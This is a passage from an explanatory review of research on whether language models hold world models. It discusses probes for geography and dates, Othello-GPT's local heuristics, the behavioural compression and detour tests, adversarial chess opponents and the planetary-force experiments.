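| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

Entity vectors match Pythia on places and are statistically level with Llama-2 on dates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, which must identify each entity from its name, while each vector is already matched to the right entity. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied much of the data. Barenholtz treats them as an existence proof that fixed associations can produce most of the score once the referent is known. $R^2$ also somewhat overstates how well the vectors do. Pythia has about the same $R^2$ but half the median error, because a few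 very large misses can dominate a sum of squares.

The correlations within countries test whether a probe can tell apart the positions of places in the same country, such as Lille and Marseille. They compare predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average, so knowing the country no longer helps. These correlations are close to zero for GloVe and weak even for Llama-2. Barenholtz found that predicting each country's average position gives nearly perfect scores across the dataset, 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Replacing every Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for its country raised the latitude score from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences that the probe predicted between places in the same country made its latitude predictions less accurate overall.

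The same pattern is stronger for dates. Knowing the century gives a rounded $R^2$ of 1.00, but nothing in the table usefully orders people from the same century.

There is some evidence that Llama-2 has more than country labels. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on what was left. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above those of the ordinary probe, presumably because most of that probe's weights serve to distinguish countries. Also removing what GloVe contained beyond the country lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. This is probably the paper's best evidence that Llama-2 has finer geographic information than word vectors do. That finer information may still come from labels for provinces or states, which would repeat the original problem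 at a smaller scale. For historical figures, the same procedure left a correlation of just 0.03 within centuries.

The extra geographic information comes from processing the name in context. Llama-2's input vectors, averaged over a name's tokens, score only 0.53 and 0.60, so combining the tokens of a long name accounts for little of the gain.

Barenholtz also ran a harder version of Gurnee and Tegmark's test by holding out whole continents. When only one country is held out, a probe can still learn from its neighbours, most of which are missing when the whole continent is held out. Every probe did worse on the continent test than guessing the average. The Llama-2 probe scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median longitude error was over 150° with the Americas held out. The models did a little better with time. When a block of death years was held out, Llama-2 scored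 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

The failure on held-out continents could come from the probe, since a linear fit need not hold far outside its training range. But it removes one argument that the model has a global coordinate system which the probe simply reads off. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding can't settle whether language models have world models. The largest model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, so larger ones might do better on the held-out continents. A more informative test would use items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names suggest.

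### Directions for north, late and left

One way to limit what a probe can memorize is to give it almost nothing to learn from. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used no trained probe at all. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and chose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale. Adding up the differences within each pair gives an axis:

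$$d = \sum (p_1 - p_2)$$

They then ranked other texts by how closely their vectors pointed along $d$. With two pairs of places per axis, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.615 with true latitude and 0.795 with true longitude, so about 81% of pairs of places were in the right order for latitude and 90% for longitude. Four places are too few to determine the position of every country, so the ordering must already be in the vectors.

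This addresses the worry about the probe better than the one about word statistics. Feuerstein and colleagues did not test static vectors as a baseline, and the "cold" minus "warm" score suggests that static vectors would also do fairly well. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, possibly because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

Their results for time suggest that the signal comes from changing subject matter. Axes built from dated news articles correctly ordered days between the example dates but did not extend reliably to earlier or later periods. The paper describes the signal as a local ordering tied to the events of a period and lists topical drift and jargon among the possible causes. A model that associates 2020 with one set of stories and 2025 with another could produce this ordering without representing time itself.

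Feuerstein and colleagues also divided the globe into three stretches to test whether longitude forms a loop. The stretch from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan had a correlation of 0.848, which they take as a hint of a loop. But each stretch had its own axis, and an axis that only separated Asian cities from American ones would put much of this stretch in order.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim on different evidence. They gave a Llama-3.2 model short prompts such as "The cup is above the table" and looked for directions in its activations that represented "above", "left" and so on. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly, but this is an easy case because the prompt names the relation.

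The researchers tested whether the directions combine like those of real space, so that "above" plus "right" gives "diagonally above and right". After they reduced the activations to the few dimensions that best captured these relations, the sum and the direction for the combined relation were about 6° apart on average. In the full activations, the angle was 67°. The spatial geometry is therefore a small part of what the model represents about these phrases, and the researchers selected that part because it captured the relations.

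Tehenan and colleagues also added each direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases, including every case for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% of those for "behind". They made the edit at the last token, just before the model answered, and counted a success when the matching word appeared. Adding the "left" direction might move the object in an internal scene, or it might just make the word "left" more likely. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing a disc altered which moves were legal elsewhere on the board. A comparable test would move a cup and then ask about the book beside it. Tehenan and colleagues also did not study movement, which they acknowledge a full world model would need to include.

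*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) comes closer to a test of consequences. Its tasks include following a series of spatial instructions. Replacing activations in the middle layers with those for a different spatial state shifted the model's answers towards the path that would follow from that state. The same change in the last layers had little effect, which makes it less likely that the edit just inserted an answer. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on orientation tasks by 29%, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference. The model was using a spatial state to work something out, but the prompt had supplied the layout, so the result concerns tracking a described scene, not geography learned in training.

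## Tests of how the state is computed and whether it generalizes

The probes and edits established that Othello-GPT holds a board state and uses it to choose moves. They did not show how the network computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. It could use one compact procedure that works anywhere on the board, or a bag of heuristics (many narrow rules). A compact procedure should carry over to unfamiliar situations, while narrow rules may not.

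### Rules for a few squares at a time

In 2024, students in a research programme created by Neel Nanda tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT and concluded in an interim report that it probably computes the board state with many independent rules, each applying to a small part of the board. Mitchell describes one of these rules in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*: if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty.

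Another rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4. If B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its labels for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved. Suppose Black plays A4 when White has discs on B4 and C4 and Black has one on D4. The two white discs turn black, so the shift is correct for all three squares. But the rule depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on who owns the discs. If there is no black disc at the far end of the row of white discs, they stay white and the rule shifts their labels the wrong way. The network usually still reaches the right labels for B4 and C4, but in later layers.

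The students also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. The rule that a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs makes 1,036 patterns when written out for every square, direction and length of line. The students looked for neurons that are active when certain patterns are present and inactive otherwise, and scored them with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of a neuron's active cases in which one of its patterns is present, and recall $R$ is the share of cases with a pattern in which the neuron is active. When they counted only neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that each matched a single move, and required an $F_1$ above 0.99, they found a match for 75.2% of the patterns. When they counted all neurons with an $F_1$ above 0.9, the figure was 90.6%.

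Switching off these neurons in layers four to seven lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. In the last layer, switching them off raised the probability of the matching move by 15%, so the neurons there normally make legal moves less likely. The students suggest that this evens out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games. The neurons therefore affect the matching moves, but the small effects before the last layer suggest that the network does not depend on any one of them.

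The students could not rule out that the network contains a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules, but they called the bag of heuristics their best guess.

Some readers replied that a network like this could hardly work any other way. A person would update a board after each move, up to 60 times, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't simply reuse the board it computed one move earlier. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, an attention head can draw only on what earlier tokens' activations contain at the same depth in the network. If the board after move 20 is complete only at the sixth layer, the first five layers can't use it to compute the board after move 21. The network must work from partial results, and quick rules that are usually right are a sensible way to do that.

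Another reply was that a compact algorithm may look like a bag of heuristics when all its steps run at once. A program that finds legal moves might be a few nested loops, but a computer running it performs a long series of local checks. Someone without the source code would have only the order of the checks as a clue to the loops, and would lose that clue if the checks ran in parallel. On this view, the test is whether a short description can generate the whole list of rules.

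The 1,036 patterns meet that condition, since they are one rule of Othello written out for the whole board. Neurons that match most of them are therefore as consistent with an algorithm running in parallel as with a bag of heuristics. The A4 rule is better evidence for heuristics because it sometimes gives the wrong answer. But if the network applies shifted copies of that rule elsewhere on the board, the copies could still share a short description.

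### Epicycles and orreries

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell says that a world model should cause the right outputs and also be abstract, or compressed, instead of resting on large sets of statistical associations. Getting answers from it should also not take much work. She thinks nobody has shown that Othello-GPT's board representation meets the last two conditions. If the students are right, she considers it closer to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions with circles moving on circles, than to a modern orrery.

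She also expects a good model to adapt to new situations, such as Othello on a 10×10 board. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares, so a fairer test would keep the rules and vocabulary the same and change only the situations.

She concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models lack strong evidence, but concedes that people probably mix world models with heuristics too. She guesses that people have to form abstractions because their memory, processing speed and energy are limited, while a large network can store enormous numbers of specific rules. Similar constraints might therefore push machines towards abstraction. Reliance on specific rules is then a matter of degree, and the remaining question is how well a given mixture of rules and world models handles new situations.

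### Same state, same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests of a model's implicit world model that need no access to activations. The tests treat the world as a finite set of states, with each token leading from one state to another. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states.

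Checking only whether a model's next token is legal can miss serious failures. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full. A model that picks columns at random contains no information about the grid, but with 1,000 rows it would pick a legal move in more than 99% of states, because few states have a full column. Telling two states apart may require checking many moves ahead.

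For two sequences, let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the continuations, of any length, that the rules allow after each. Let $\hat A_1$ and $\hat A_2$ be those that the model allows, meaning that it gives every token a probability above 1%. Let $B$ contain the continuations that the rules allow after the first sequence but not the second, cut off at the first token that makes the difference, and let $\hat B$ be the model's version of $B$. Then

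$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (\hat A_1 \setminus \hat A_2)|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap (A_1 \setminus A_2)|}{|\hat B|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. If both sequences lead to the same state, there are no real differences, so the model passes only if $\hat B$ is empty. Vafa and colleagues call this the compression test.

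The researchers trained networks on taxi trips in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Both almost always predicted a legal next turn. Linear probes identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the first network and 99% of the time in the second. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. They also tested the two Othello networks from the original study, one trained on random games and the other on championship games.

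Finally, Vafa and colleagues added detours by sometimes replacing a network's choice with a random legal one, and counted how many routes or games were still valid. The table gives their results, with detours at 10% of steps.

| Training data | Compression | Precision | Recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
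| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A probe could read the current position from the network trained on shortest routes, and the network gave excellent directions, but it usually failed once it left its own route. Detours at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes to 69%.

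Othello-GPT trained on random games passed almost perfectly, although the students found local rules in this kind of network. Many local rules can therefore produce behaviour consistent with the state, at least for positions that can arise in legal play. The training data seem to matter greatly, since the network trained on championship games failed. Random games and random walks include many strange situations that experts and efficient drivers avoid.

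The compression test is strict because a pair of sequences fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a token that the model gives less than 1% after the other sequence. The random-walk network scored only 0.50, yet 97% of its routes were still valid when detours replaced half its turns. The 1% threshold is also a problem for the championship network, which may give a legal move a low probability because it is a bad move. The detour results don't depend on the threshold, so they are better evidence that the championship network is fragile.

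Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored 0.21 on compression. This result comes from 2024 models and is a poor guide to current ones.

Next-token training may be part of the cause. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* argues that it mainly makes activations more similar for histories that share a next token. The researchers trained small networks on artificial street maps and compared histories that had different next steps but led to the same place one step later. After ordinary training, the activations for these histories were no more similar than those for random pairs. Training on two future tokens at once raised their cosine similarity to 0.21 above the random level.

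But two-token training can also create false shortcuts. In a toy model with the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, it strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so learning to predict E from A strengthened A's links to both.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random detours may miss a network's worst failures. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and had a program play White against them. The program chooses the legal move after which the network assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. A network is *sound* if it never answers a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move, so one counterexample refutes soundness.

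None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but one trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent. Another, trained on 16 million human games, failed in fewer than 40% of games that began with familiar openings, but its failure rate rose to 67% after 20 random opening moves and 86% after 60. Many networks also became unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the longest in their training data, which suggests that they rely partly on sequence length.

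Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from the networks' activations. The opponent was much less effective at causing illegal moves when it chose moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible. In networks trained on the larger datasets, more than four fifths of the illegal moves it did cause were also illegal on the board the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the networks.

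That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. Their probes read the last layer, and a network may have already used the board by then. They also found that changes that would improve the probe's reading are nearly perpendicular to changes that would improve the next move. But the activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Editing the board in the middle layers, as the Othello researchers did, would be a more direct test.

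### Planets without gravity

A network might handle every position in one task and still fail to use what it learned in another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, compare this to the difference between Kepler, who described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton, whose laws explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

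$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

The researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true state of each system, the same search on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

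The researchers applied a more general version of the test to Othello. They created 100 small datasets in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1, and trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset. If the network generalizes from the board, it should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, the network previously trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A network without that previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

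Vafa and colleagues also tested tasks with meaningful labels. In one, the network had to judge which colour had more discs, and previous Othello training raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%. One possible explanation is that the network represents the board square by square and so gives similar answers for similar boards. That helps when counting discs but lowers the score when the labels are random.

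Vafa and colleagues suggest instead that the network groups boards that allow the same next moves. For different boards, the network scored 0.46 when they shared the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. Boards with the same legal moves probably tend to look alike, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit result partly to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring bins were close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained token vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. That imprecision makes it hard for the network to compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

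Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With only two, the $R^2$ rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. So the network had something like Kepler's model when it received 100 positions and something like Newton's when it received two.

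The reason is visible in a standard approximation for the next position:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only the last two positions needs some equivalent of $\vec a$ to predict a curve. A network given a long history can instead fit the ellipse and continue along it, which also gave more accurate predictions in these experiments.

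This weakens the inference that a network that hasn't learned Newton's law has only a jumble of heuristics, since it may have learned a different compact model. However, Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, which can't show that the network uses the force or would apply it to a new task. They also gave the sun's pull the same strength in every system, so their network didn't have to learn how force depends on mass.

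The 2025 study included a small test of three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

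### Whether internals or behaviour should decide

Vafa and colleagues argue for judging a network by how it behaves on new tasks. Several states may be decodable from the same activations, and a probe alone can't identify which one the network uses. Probes also depend on how researchers label the state, as with the labels "mine" and "yours" in Othello. Tests of behaviour avoid this problem because they only check whether two sequences lead to the same state. Researchers must still specify the right set of states, though, and a network that organizes its knowledge differently may appear to have no model.

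Beckmann and Queloz, by contrast, argue that even broad success can't show whether a network relies on a few unifying principles or many shallow heuristics. Their main example of a network that relies on a principle is a small one that Nanda and other researchers trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13. At first the network memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

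Examining the weights and switching off parts of the network showed that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle. Adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other, and since a full turn ends where it began, only the remainder is left. A test of behaviour would have shown that the network could add new numbers, but not how it did so.

For Othello, Beckmann and Queloz rely on the linear probes and the edits, and add an argument from the layout of the board. When they reduced the probes' directions to two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other in a recognizable grid. They caution that the probing method may produce some of this pattern and that they did not test whether the network uses it. They accept the students' local rules as part of a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which sophisticated methods operate alongside crude shortcuts.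 They think a network can have some understanding of a subject even if it also uses shortcuts.

They also acknowledge that a good mechanism may not control the output. Other researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly processes the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument when it included an absurd premise, such as that all vegetation is an institution. A researcher might therefore conclude from behaviour alone that the models had not learned the logical rule, or expect from the circuit alone that they would follow it.
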